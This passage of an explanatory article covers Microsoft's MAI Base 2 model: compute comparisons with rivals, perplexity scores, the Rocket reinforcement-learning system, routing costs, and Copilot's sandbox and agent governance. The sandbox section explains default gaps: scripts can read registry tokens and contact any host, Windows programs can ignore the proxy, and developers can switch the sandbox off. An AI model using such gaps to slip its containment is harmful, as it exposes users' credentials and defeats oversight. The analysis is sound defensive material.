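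The claim can't be literally true, because by the usual formula Base 2 took about 2.6 times as much computation as DeepSeek's model. It makes sense only for a smaller model, trained with Microsoft's new methods and just good enough to match DeepSeek's. Microsoft instead used part of its efficiency gain to train a larger model.

Magic explains how to make such a comparison, and Microsoft's ladder uses the same principle. The developer trains several models of its own, fits a curve of loss against computation, and finds the computation at which the curve reaches the rival's loss. Dividing the rival's computation by this figure gives the multiple. Developers usually express the loss in bits per byte, because models that split text into different tokens are otherwise hard to compare.

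Microsoft's multiple ranges from 4.2 to 12.3 depending on the test, so "one twelfth" reflects its best result. By the formula's estimate, a Microsoft model would need between 0.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to match DeepSeek. Even the low end of the range would be a large advance.

These multiples depend heavily on the choice of text. Magic made the same comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and advertises a factor of about 50. Its factor was 21 on mathematics research papers and 127 on worked solutions to mathematics problems, a sixfold difference within one subject. Microsoft and Magic used different texts, so Magic's 50 doesn't establish that its methods are four times as efficient as Microsoft's.

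Small differences in loss also correspond to large differences in computation, because the curves are so flat. On Magic's private code, ten times as much computation reduced its model's loss by only 4%, from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte. Judging by the runs on either side of DeepSeek's score, a 1% error in measuring that score could change the multiple by a quarter to three quarters. Such errors happen. Magic found faults in some of the software for running open models and asked another company, Fireworks, to check the rivals' scores.

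Tests that a developer designs for itself can also favor its own models. Microsoft kept its test material out of the training data, but for Base 1 it used the results to decide which designs and data to keep. After many rounds of this, a model will suit those texts particularly well. DeepSeek had no chance to tune its model to Microsoft's private code. If Microsoft scored Base 2 on the same sort of material, some of its advantage probably comes from this tuning, though it is hard to believe that tuning explains the whole fourfold gap.

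The comparison with Base 1 is more informative, since Microsoft controlled the training of both models. The multiple over Base 1 is between 6.3 and 12.7. Part of the gain may come from Muon, a method for adjusting the parameters during training that Microsoft adopted for Base 2 in place of the older AdamW. DeepSeek also used Muon for V4, so Muon can't explain much of Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek.

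### What the score predicts about a finished model

At the same staff meeting, Suleyman also said that Base 2 was better than the base model, code-named Spud, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had taken a quarter of the computation. If that ratio is right, OpenAI's run took around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The comparison used confidential technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models.

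A more public test followed in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to compare their base models and set shared safety limits. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Suleyman responded the same day with scores on OpenAI's test set. Base 2 scored 0.819 and Base 1 scored 0.878. These scores are directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft's models use OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

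OpenAI's figures, as summarised by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, give these numbers some meaning:

| Base model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test set |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| MAI Base 1 | 0.878 |
| MAI Base 2 | 0.819 |
| OpenAI model that solves long-open mathematical problems | About 0.76 |

Base 1 assigned the correct next token a probability of about 42% on average (a geometric mean), and Base 2 assigns it about 44%. Base 2 took almost four times the computation to gain those two percentage points, but the entire gap between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's mathematical model is only about ten points. Base 2 is halfway between Base 1 and that model. Its loss is still above 0.8, the level below which OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.

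Suleyman was also more modest in public. In October he said Base 2 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and in November he said it was in "the same ballpark". Both statements could be true, since a model tuned to Microsoft's texts might do better than OpenAI's model on those texts and only match it on OpenAI's. Outsiders can rely more on the November comparison because it used OpenAI's test set.

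A good base score still doesn't guarantee a good product. Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that later training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pre-training. But longer reasoning can greatly improve a finished model without lowering its base model's perplexity. The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, because nobody can say how much of human writing is unpredictable. Near that limit, a very small drop in perplexity might greatly increase a model's ability.

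Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much the later stages matter. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, he estimated that capability at a fixed base perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half of the progress would have happened without better base models. The result may not carry over to closed models like Microsoft's, as Ivanov warns, but it suggests that two companies with equal base models could still produce very different products.

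### Learning without a teacher

Microsoft trained Base 1 without distillation from other companies' models, on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". According to the June report, distilled models handle new situations poorly and are harder to steer, and both weaknesses matter most during the long reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

Microsoft pre-trained the model without text generated by language models, ready-made open training sets, or anything from Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models and data. Microsoft's own crawler collected most of the web pages. Willison (2026) quotes a total of about 1.2 trillion pages, of which 794 billion remained after Microsoft filtered out adult and pirated material.

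Microsoft also put a lot of work into removing repetition. If the same page turns up hundreds of times, a large model tends to memorise it instead of learning anything general. Exact copies are easy to find, but similar solutions to programming exercises are harder, because thousands of students write nearly the same code independently. Microsoft used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find texts with similar meanings, and kept only a few of each. It also used language models to choose which parts of some pages to keep, but didn't let them add any words.

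Other companies' models therefore had some influence on Base 1's training data. Some of their writing must also have ended up in it. Microsoft tries to detect and remove AI-generated text, but it collected web pages up to September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and no detector catches everything. The policy is still a meaningful restriction because it rules out deliberately copying another model.

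Microsoft's claim that its data is "clean" is more doubtful. The company bought or licensed some of its material, followed websites' instructions to crawlers, and left out private customer data unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it. But Willison objects that Base 1 has the same licensing problems as other large models, because Microsoft trained it on a crawl of the public web. An author whose page doesn't block crawlers hasn't necessarily agreed to its use in training, so the model won't suit customers who want one trained only on licensed work.

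The policy made training harder mainly after pre-training. MAI Thinking 1 started reinforcement learning without having seen any examples of step-by-step reasoning, so it had to discover by trial and error what it could have learned directly from a stronger model's transcripts. After thousands of steps of this training, it was competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on many tests, which proves that a company can get that far without distillation. To prove that a distilled model would have stalled earlier, Microsoft would still have to train two otherwise identical models, one of them on a teacher's outputs, and compare how far each improved.

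Microsoft does allow distillation from its own models, and used it to train MAI Thinking 1. This could make Base 2 valuable even if few customers use it directly. With 80 billion active parameters, it is expensive to run for simple tasks like renaming a variable or sorting a complaint. But Microsoft could distill some of its ability into models small enough to do those tasks for a fraction of a cent, without needing anyone else's outputs.

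## Rocket, Microsoft's system for reinforcement learning

Rocket is Microsoft's system for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Microsoft used Rocket for MAI Thinking 1, the June flagship, and is now using it on MAI Base 2, which has nearly three times as many parameters. Microsoft has to teach Base 2 to solve problems and use tools before distilling it into cheaper models, and it does this mainly through RL.

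RL used to be a small addition to pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, RL took about 5% as many chip-hours as pre-training, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026). For Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pre-training. Reflection ran 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts. RL's share of the computation is smaller than its share of chip-hours, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text than when they train.

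### One cycle of training

Microsoft AI described the June version of Rocket in its report on MAI Thinking 1. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, one cycle goes roughly like this:

1. A controller sends out the problem, and a pool of chips generates 16 attempts. If none succeeds, or if 13 or more do, Rocket drops the problem. Otherwise it goes on to a full set of 128.
2. A grader scores each attempt. In mathematics it checks the final answer, in programming it runs tests, and for open-ended requests another model can act as judge.
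3. A separate group of chips, the trainer, adjusts the model's weights (its parameters). Tokens from better-than-average attempts become more likely, and tokens from worse ones become less likely.
4. After five such adjustments, the trainer sends the new weights to the generating chips, which use them for further attempts.

The size of the push in step 3 depends on how an attempt did compared with the others on the same problem. If attempt *i* earned the reward *R*<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

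$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If 32 of the 128 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. If only 13 succeed, each success has an advantage of nearly +3, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the sensible steps in an attempt that ended with a wrong answer.

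The reward also affects what customers later pay, because Microsoft subtracted a penalty for long attempts. The penalty was a quarter of the problem's pass rate, multiplied by the attempt's length as a share of the maximum. An attempt of half the maximum length lost 0.1 on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solved 10% of the time. This discouraged rambling on easy problems while still letting the model reason at length on hard ones. Microsoft removed the penalty in the last stage, when attempts could run to 128,000 tokens.

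### Failures, slow attempts and old weights

Generating the attempts takes most of the hardware. Microsoft's largest run for the June report used 4,864 GB300 chips, of which 4,096 generated text and 768 trained the model.

With that many chips, breakdowns are routine. If each chip failed once in five years on average, the run would have a failure about every nine hours, or about 160 in two months. In Rocket, each generating server tested itself and restarted if it stopped working properly. While it restarted, a router sent new requests to other servers and Rocket repeated any interrupted ones there, so a broken server slowed the run but didn't lose attempts. If too many components failed at once, the whole job restarted.

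Failures in the trainer are usually more disruptive, because its chips work together on the same update. Developers save copies of the weights so they can resume from the latest one. *RLAX* (2025) describes an RL system for Google's TPU chips in which a single controller directs the rest of the system. After an interruption, the controller rebuilds its state from the saved copy, so the run loses only the work done since that copy was made.

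Some failures are hard to notice. For example, an idle chip may have crashed or may be waiting for a program that the model has started. Rocket therefore also checked whether training was still advancing, in case the run had stalled while every component looked healthy.

Slow attempts leave chips idle even when nothing breaks. In the simplest kind of RL, the trainer can't start until every attempt in the batch has finished, as Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains. A hard task might take hours and an easy one seconds, according to *The Impossible Triangle* (2026). If each of 128 attempts had its own chip, and 127 took two minutes while the last took two hours, the chips would be busy only 2.4% of the time.

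Rocket avoids most of this waiting in large runs by working asynchronously. The generating chips start new problems while slow attempts continue, and the trainer works on the finished ones. But quick attempts arrive first and tend to come from easy problems. The Chinese company MiniMax dealt with this in the first version of its own system, Forge, with a sliding window. The trainer can take finished attempts from inside the window in any order, but the window doesn't move forward until the slow ones are done.

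Asynchronous training also means that the trainer may adjust the weights many times before a long attempt finishes, so the attempt shows what an older version of the model would do. In June, Microsoft discarded attempts made with weights more than eight versions (40 adjustments) old. Hard problems usually need the longest attempts, so a much stricter limit would have discarded many of the most useful examples. When Microsoft allowed longer attempts, it also made each adjustment about a tenth smaller so that old and new versions differed less.

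Sending out the new weights is a large job because a full copy of Base 2 takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the trainer and the generating servers divide the weights among their chips differently. At the start of a run, Rocket works out where each piece has to go, then reuses that plan. Some systems load new weights in the middle of an attempt, which Lambert calls an in-flight update. This saves waiting, but a single attempt can then contain text from several versions of the model.

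### Two probabilities for the same token

The trainer corrects for old weights with the importance ratio, which is its own probability for a token divided by the generator's:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y_t \mid \text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\text{generator}}(y_t \mid \text{earlier text})}$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*. If the generator gave it a probability of 20% and the trainer gives it 25%, the ratio is 1.25. The trainer multiplies the token's advantage by this ratio, within limits.

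If both programs have the same weights, every ratio should be exactly 1. The ratios often differ from 1, however, because the programs do the arithmetic differently. The generator produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes long stretches of text at once, so they may add the same numbers in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result.

*Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in bfloat16, or bf16, a common 16-bit number format. The next number above 2 that bf16 can represent is 2.015625. If a program adds 0.0078125 to 2, the result lies halfway between the two and rounds back to 2, and the same happens if it adds 0.0078125 again. But if the program first adds 0.0078125 to itself, it gets 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

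Such differences can matter more in a mixture of experts. When the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap them. The token then passes through different parameters in the trainer than it did in the generator, and its probability may change by much more than the original error.

Small differences can also add up over a long attempt. The ratio for the whole attempt is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If *d*<sub>t</sub> is the difference between the trainer's and the generator's log-probability for token *t*, then

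$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\right)$$

A steady difference of 0.001 over 10,000 tokens adds up to 10, so the ratio is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. If the difference is in the other direction, the ratio is 1/22,000, and the attempt counts for almost nothing. At 128,000 tokens, the longest that Microsoft allowed, the ratio in the first case would have 56 digits.

Errors with random signs largely cancel out. If each error has a magnitude of 0.001 and is equally likely to be positive or negative, the sum over 10,000 tokens is typically around 0.1 in either direction, so the ratio stays between about 0.9 and 1.1.

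The errors don't cancel completely, though, because the generator also chooses the tokens. If its probability for a token is slightly too high, it writes that token slightly too often, so overestimates appear more often in the text. For small errors, this produces a steady difference per token of about half the average squared error. Errors of 0.001 would hardly matter even over 10,000 tokens, but errors of 0.1 would produce a difference of 0.005 per token, which would add up to 50 over the same length.

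Microsoft's training formula treats each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios together, so a difference of 0.001 gives a harmless ratio of 1.001. This makes the correction imperfect, because it ignores how differences early in an attempt affect the text that follows. The figure of 22,000 therefore shows why exact correction is impractical over long attempts, but Rocket wouldn't use it in an update.

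Single tokens can still have extreme ratios. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.01% and the trainer gives it 1%, the ratio is 100. The standard formula limits most extreme ratios, but not when a token in a failed attempt has a much higher probability under the trainer than it had under the generator. Microsoft found that these unlimited ratios sometimes caused sudden, enormous updates, so it made the trainer ignore ratios above 50.

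Microsoft also tried to reduce the differences themselves. It used bf16 in both programs and made the trainer send each token to the same experts the generator had used. The generator sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 97% of the probability, so Microsoft excluded the same unlikely tokens in the trainer.

Early in Rocket's development, small differences sometimes built up until a training run collapsed. Restoring an earlier copy of the model often didn't help, because the weights had been damaged many steps before anyone could see it. Microsoft instead collected around a million of the run's successful attempts, trained a fresh copy of the model on them and resumed from there. Collapses became less frequent as the system improved.

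The same method can transfer reasoning skills to a new base model. Base 2 may therefore have started with some of what MAI Thinking 1 had learned, in which case its progress would be partly due to the earlier months of RL. Such a transfer wouldn't break Microsoft's rule against distilling other companies' models.

### How others have made the numbers match

A test that uses little compute can find mismatches between generating and training software before an expensive run begins. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, which Rocket used to generate text in June, had its generating and training software score the same tokens from DeepSeek V4. The comparison found two differences in how the programs implemented the model, neither of which better rounding would have fixed.

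The clearest measurement of the damage comes from the AI company Fireworks. It is reported in *IsoExec* (2026) from vLLM, a project that makes open-source software for running language models. Fireworks trained GLM-5.2 with an average difference between the programs of about 0.013. If that is an average per token, as is usual, it is 13 times the steady difference in the example above. The trainer discarded about 45% of the tokens because their ratios were outside its limits, and the reward collapsed around step 20. In another run, the two programs' results matched to the last bit, the trainer discarded no tokens, and training stayed stable.

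An exact match is harder to achieve on larger systems. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrated one on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. It used matching low-level routines in both programs, but developers still had to keep two versions of the model aligned. vLLM's later work uses one model definition for both programs and extends the method to asynchronous RL.

At Google, Zhang and colleagues got identical probabilities on 64 TPU chips. They fixed the order of additions within each chip and between chips, and reused the generating software's calculations in the trainer. They also had the generating software rescore a finished text all at once, and compared the result with the probabilities from both programs. This showed whether a mismatch arose inside the generating software or between it and the trainer.

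These methods remove only the differences that come from arithmetic. In an asynchronous system such as Rocket, the generator's weights may be dozens of adjustments old, so some ratios should differ from 1. Matching the arithmetic still helps, because the remaining differences then reflect real changes to the model. It may be slower, since a fixed order of additions isn't always the fastest for the hardware.

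Microsoft's choice of bf16 is open to question. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes training a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the almost trivial task of giving shorter answers. Training failed with the trainer's default 32-bit format, even though that format is more precise than bf16. The article also cites work by Qi and colleagues, who blamed bf16's coarse rounding for the mismatch and removed the problem by switching to FP16. FP16 also uses 16 bits but devotes more of them to precision, which gives it a narrower range. Microsoft said bf16 was more stable than the lower-precision formats it had tried, which leaves open whether FP16 would have been better.

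MiniMax also runs RL on a model as large as Base 2. On 4 December, its *Forge V2.0* (2026) described RL on a model with three trillion parameters, using a context of one million tokens and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips.

### What Microsoft said about Rocket in November

Microsoft said in November that Rocket could support runs of weeks or months on thousands of chips, and that it was training Base 2 without distillation from other companies' models. Times of Oman's *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models* (2026) carried a news agency's account of the statement. It covers some of the problems better than others:

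| Problem | What Microsoft said about Rocket | Not in the news agency's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware failures | It recovers and continues without restarting the whole run | How often failures happen and how much work each one costs |
| Slow attempts | Microsoft can adjust the computing resources | How Rocket schedules slow attempts, and how long chips sit idle |
| Old weights | Nothing specific | The current age limit, and the share of attempts that Rocket discards |
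| Numerical differences | Microsoft improved consistency between training and generation | How large the remaining difference is, and whether the results match exactly |

Adjustable computing resources could let Microsoft replace broken chips during a long run and shift capacity between generation and training. As a model takes on harder tasks and its attempts get longer, generation needs a larger share of the chips, so the best split at the start of a run may work poorly two months later.

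The improvement in numerical consistency is harder to judge. It could be an exact match, like Google's, or a refinement of the June methods, which only made the differences smaller. Readers could compare Rocket with the two Fireworks runs if they knew its average difference per token and the share of tokens that the trainer discards.

### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8

Microsoft reported that Base 2, still in training, had recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on a reasoning benchmark that combines several public and private tests. It also said the model was "on track" to pass GPT-5.6 Sol in the coming weeks. Times of Oman's report doesn't name the tests or give their weights, the models' scores or their reasoning effort, so the size of the lead is unclear.

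Averaging test scores can hide large weaknesses, as MAI Code 2's average hid its low score on SWE-Atlas. The result can also depend heavily on how much each test counts, as Microsoft's June results for MAI Thinking 1 show. The model beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the mathematics competition AIME 2025, by 97.0% to 95.6%, but lost on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 46.0% to 59.1%. In a weighted average of the two tests, MAI Thinking 1 would lead only if AIME counted for more than 90%. A "reasoning" benchmark may well leave out command-line work, although customers who want an agent would care about it.

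As in the comparison with DeepSeek, Microsoft's private tests could favour its own model. Outsiders can't check whether the tests resemble the tasks used in Base 2's RL training.

The timing of the comparison could also make Base 2 look better than it is. Developers test a model repeatedly during training, and its score varies from one test to the next. If the model is really one point behind its rival, and chance typically moves its score by a point, a single test would put it ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one of 20 tests would do so 97% of the time. A lead that lasted over several later versions would be much better evidence than the first version to score higher than the rival.

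Microsoft's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The company described MAI Thinking 1's progress in RL as log-linear, which means each doubling of training steps adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds three points, the next three take another 2,000 steps, and the three after that take 4,000. The model could therefore close a small remaining gap within weeks but might need months to close a larger one.

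The finished model could also score differently from the one in training. Microsoft trained three specialist versions of MAI Thinking 1, one for science and competitive programming, one for agent work, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. A final round of RL improved the combined model's safety and style, but its reasoning slowly got worse unless the training included some science and coding problems. If Microsoft follows the same plan with Base 2, customers will get a model that has gone through several more stages of training than the one Microsoft compared with Opus 4.8.

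## Model routing, sandboxes and governance for agents

Microsoft sells its cheap models alongside tools that choose a model for each request, limit what an agent can access on a computer, and record what the agent does. Smith sees the Ignite announcements as a move towards managing AI coding as company infrastructure rather than as another developer tool.

Low prices increase the need for such tools because they remove a limit on use. At $6 a task, somebody will probably ask whether the task is worth doing. At 31 cents, Microsoft's figure for MAI Code 2, a company can set agents to work on every open bug overnight. If its agents run 200,000 commands a day and one in 100,000 does some harm, such as deleting the wrong folder, the company will have an average of two accidents a day, possibly when no staff are working.

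Several of the tools came out before Ignite, and Microsoft extended some of them there:

| Tool | What it does | Release status | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foundry model router | Picks one of more than 40 models for each request | Already on sale; new Auto option in preview | A charge for the text the router reads, plus the chosen model's price |
| GitHub Copilot Fusion | Routes coding work and combines models within a task | Introduced on 28 October | GitHub's AI credits |
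| Copilot local sandbox | Restricts commands on the developer's own computer | Generally available since 7 October | Included with Copilot |
| Copilot cloud sandbox | Runs the work on GitHub's servers | In preview since June | About 17 cents an hour with 8 GiB of memory, at June prices |
| Agent 365 | Keeps a register of a company's agents, with their owners, risks and costs | Launched in May; many of the Ignite additions in preview | Some features need an Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence |

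The licence requirement comes from Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026). InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) also reports a standalone Azure AI Gateway, a checkpoint between a company's software and the models it uses.

Microsoft has further controls for agents that developers build in Foundry. Limits on the outgoing connections of agents hosted there are generally available, tools for managing fleets of agents and their costs are in public preview, and safety filters with a customer's own rules are in private preview (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*). Developers can also preview the Copilot harness in Foundry. Microsoft runs the agent's loop and sandbox there, while the developer supplies the knowledge, skills and tools (Hollan, 2026, *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026*).

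### How a router chooses

An agent can call a model dozens of times in a single task. Planning a change to a program may need a strong model, but summarising test output usually doesn't. A router chooses which model to use for each call.

Foundry's router works in two steps, according to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026). It first removes the models that can't serve the request, for example because they don't accept images or can't use the necessary tools. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer, based on the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The default mode weighs that estimate against cost. Customers can instead choose a Quality mode for difficult or critical work, or a Cost mode for simple, high-volume requests.

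Administrators can also limit which models the router can use. A company might allow only models its lawyers have approved and enforce the list through Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for company-wide rules. Each response includes the name of the model that generated it, so the company can check afterwards which models the router chose.

In Copilot Fusion's "cascade" pattern, a cheap model tries the task first, and Fusion checks the output before accepting it or passing the work to a stronger model. In the "critique" pattern, one model writes a draft, another reviews it and the first revises it. Fusion can also send the work straight to a single model.

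A cascade has better information than a router that uses only the request, because it can also use the first model's attempt. A bug that sounds trivial in the request may turn out to involve half the program. But the user also pays for the failed attempt and the check, and a cascade works only if the check can detect a bad answer.

### The arithmetic of a mixed fleet

Suppose a company sends a share *s* of its tasks to a cheap model, which costs a fraction *c* of the expensive one. If a share *f* of the cheap attempts fail and the expensive model has to repeat them, the average cost, compared with using only the expensive model, is

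$$sc + (1-s) + sf$$

If all tasks are equally large, none fail, and 90% of them go to a model that costs 5% as much, the total is 0.045 + 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5% of the original cost. The 5% is close to the ratio between Microsoft's figures for Code 2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

As in the MDASH example, most of the remaining bill goes to the expensive model. Failures and large tasks therefore matter much more than a further cut in the cheap model's price:

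| Situation | Share of the original cost |
| --- | --- |
| Every cheap attempt succeeds | 14.5% |
| The expensive model repeats 10% of the cheap attempts | 23.5% |
| The expensive model repeats 30% of the cheap attempts | 41.5% |
| Every cheap attempt succeeds, but the hard tasks are five times as large | 38.9% |
| The hard tasks are five times as large, and 10% of the cheap attempts need repeating | 45.4% |

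The cases with larger tasks are probably the more realistic ones, since hard tasks tend to need more steps and more reasoning.

The router's mistakes also add to the cost. If 100 of 1,000 equally large tasks are hard and the router classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it sends 90 hard tasks and 90 easy ones to the expensive model. Half of that model's work is then unnecessary, and the total cost is 22.1% of the original.

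The other ten hard tasks go to the cheap model. When it fails, the company pays for a second attempt if somebody notices, and otherwise saves money but is left with bad code. Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026) therefore argues for judging routers by the cost of accepted outcomes rather than by token price.

### How routing fails

Foundry's router can change an application's behaviour even when the customer has changed nothing. By default it uses Microsoft's whole pool of models, which Microsoft updates automatically. In August Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). The cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis objected that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." A new model may return answers in the same format as before but refuse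 different requests or choose different tools. Customers who pick their own subset of models avoid this, because the router doesn't use new models until the customer adds them.

Adding a model can also reduce how much text the router reliably accepts. InfoQ reports that Microsoft advises assuming the context window of the smallest model in the pool. If a company adds a model with a 128,000-token window to a pool of models with million-token windows, a 300,000-token request succeeds only if the router picks one of the million-token models.

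Switching models in the middle of a task can cancel the saving from using a cheaper one, because one model can't use another's cached input. Suppose an expensive model costs $5.00 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.50 per million for cached input, a cheap model costs a tenth as much for each, and the conversation has reached 200,000 tokens. Rereading the conversation from the expensive model's cache costs 10 cents, the same as having the cheap model read it fresh. If the router switches back after the expensive model's cache has expired, rereading the conversation costs $1.00.

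Microsoft's router has a session affinity feature, now in preview, that keeps a conversation on the same model while the cache is probably still available and the model's estimated quality is comparable with that of the others.

Long sessions also make it harder for a router to judge what is at stake. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a competing router that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. Practitioners have questioned whether it can still judge the stakes late in a long agent session. "Yes, go ahead" looks like an easy message, even if it authorises the deletion of a database that the user mentioned 40 steps earlier. Foundry's router reads the conversation so far, which should help, but it still has to connect the approval to the database.

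Some companies may prefer to choose a cheaper model once and test it thoroughly. Foundry's Agent Optimizer, also in preview, looks for cheaper configurations that still meet the customer's quality standard. It never changes a working agent automatically, so a person decides whether to adopt its suggestions.

### Measured savings

The best outside evidence is for Copilot Fusion. Artificial Analysis ran Fusion's highest setting on three coding benchmarks, and Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, reported the results:

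| System | Combined score | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | $5.59 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | $11.42 |
| Devin Fusion, a competing system that combines models | 62 | $8.00 |

Fusion scored two points lower than Claude Code at about half the cost. It also used about half as many tokens, so the saving didn't come only from cheaper tokens. Devin Fusion saved 30% with no drop in score, which suggests that the general approach works beyond Microsoft's product.

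The test compared whole products, though. Fusion ran in Copilot's command-line tool and Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the harness may account for part of the difference. Running Opus alone in Copilot would separate the harness's effect from Fusion's. The test also provides little evidence about the MAI models, because all the models that Artificial Analysis identified in Fusion's pool came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

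Fusion scored slightly below Claude Code overall, but the gap was larger on FrontierCode, which tests for mergeable code. Fusion scored 51 there and Claude Code scored 56. Teams with strict code reviews may give this test more weight than the overall average.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has promoted savings of up to 77%. That is the largest saving in GitHub's own tests, so it isn't comparable with the 51% average that Artificial Analysis measured. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026) earlier reported that Fusion's predecessor matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost, also in the company's own offline tests.

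There is less evidence for Foundry's router. InfoQ found no figures for accuracy, cost or added delay in Microsoft's August announcement, though Microsoft has published software that lets customers measure all three on their own requests. The consultancy Advania found savings of 45–50% with no significant difference in user satisfaction, but it compared the router with using GPT-4 for everything. GPT-4 is old and expensive, so replacing it with a newer model might have saved as much.

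Cloudflare's router cost a third as much as Opus 5.5 in the company's own benchmark, but its success rate was ten points lower.

### What the sandbox blocks, and what it leaves open

An agent that runs commands on a developer's computer usually has the same access as the developer. If it installs a package, the package's installation script may be able to read private keys elsewhere on the disk and send them to an attacker. A better model offers limited protection because the harmful code is in the package.

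A sandbox limits the files, networks and credentials that an agent's commands can access. GitHub built Copilot's local sandbox on Microsoft eXecution Container, which translates one set of rules into the native controls of Windows, macOS or Linux. The rules apply whichever model Copilot uses, so a router can switch models without weakening them.

GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* gives these defaults for Copilot's command-line tool:

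| | What the sandbox limits by default | What it still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | Commands can write to the current folder and the repository's Git data, and only read the rest of the repository | Reading the settings of developer tools, including access tokens for package registries |
| Network | Commands can't use the local network, with some differences between operating systems | Connecting to any internet host, unless the customer adds rules |
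| Credentials | Commands see placeholders, and a proxy adds the real Git and GitHub credentials only for approved destinations | Using those credentials to push code |

The placeholders are a clever design, because a malicious command can't leak a password it never receives. But by default, a script can read a package registry's token from the developer's settings and connect to any server on the internet, so it could steal the token even with the sandbox switched on.

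A company can close that gap by turning off access to the developer tools' settings, or by listing the hosts that commands may contact. Either change may stop some installations from working, which is presumably why GitHub chose looser defaults. On Windows, a program can also bypass the host list by ignoring the proxy settings, whereas on macOS and Linux the sandbox forces all connections through the proxy.

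Customers have to turn on the sandbox, which is off by default in the Copilot app. The app and the command-line tool have separate settings, so a developer who has protected one may wrongly assume that the other is protected too. By default, the app allows connections to the local network, but the command-line tool does not.

Even with the sandbox on, Copilot can ask permission to run a blocked command outside it. Developers who see many such requests may start approving them without reading. Administrators can require the sandbox for everyone, but a developer can switch it off for the rest of a session unless administrators also forbid bypassing it. Administrators can easily overlook this because "required" suggests that the sandbox can't be switched off.

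GitHub says that if a computer's operating system can't enforce the rules, the command stops with an error, which is better than running unprotected.

Cloud sandboxes run the work in a temporary Linux system on GitHub's servers instead of on the developer's computer, and each session is separate from the others. At GitHub's listed June prices, running a sandbox with 8 GiB of memory continuously for 30 days would cost about $124, not counting storage. That would pay for about 400 tasks on MAI Code 2 at Microsoft's average cost per task, so with a model this cheap, the sandbox becomes a noticeable part of the bill.

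### From request to merged change

Sandboxes limit single commands, while central governance covers who owns each agent, what it may do and what it spends. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch in May.

A registered agent can have its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and access. If an agent uses an employee's account instead, the logs may not show whether the agent or the employee deleted a file, and stopping the agent may mean locking out the employee. Microsoft is extending these identities to agents from other companies, including Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects to finish in December.

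Consider a developer who asks Copilot's cloud agent to fix a rounding error in a company's invoices. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes most of the checks between that request and the finished change:

1. **Request.** The agent starts only if the developer has permission to change the repository.
2. **Identity and model.** If the company has given the agent its own identity, it can assess the agent's risk separately and withdraw its access. A company that routes the agent's requests through Foundry can also limit the choice of models.
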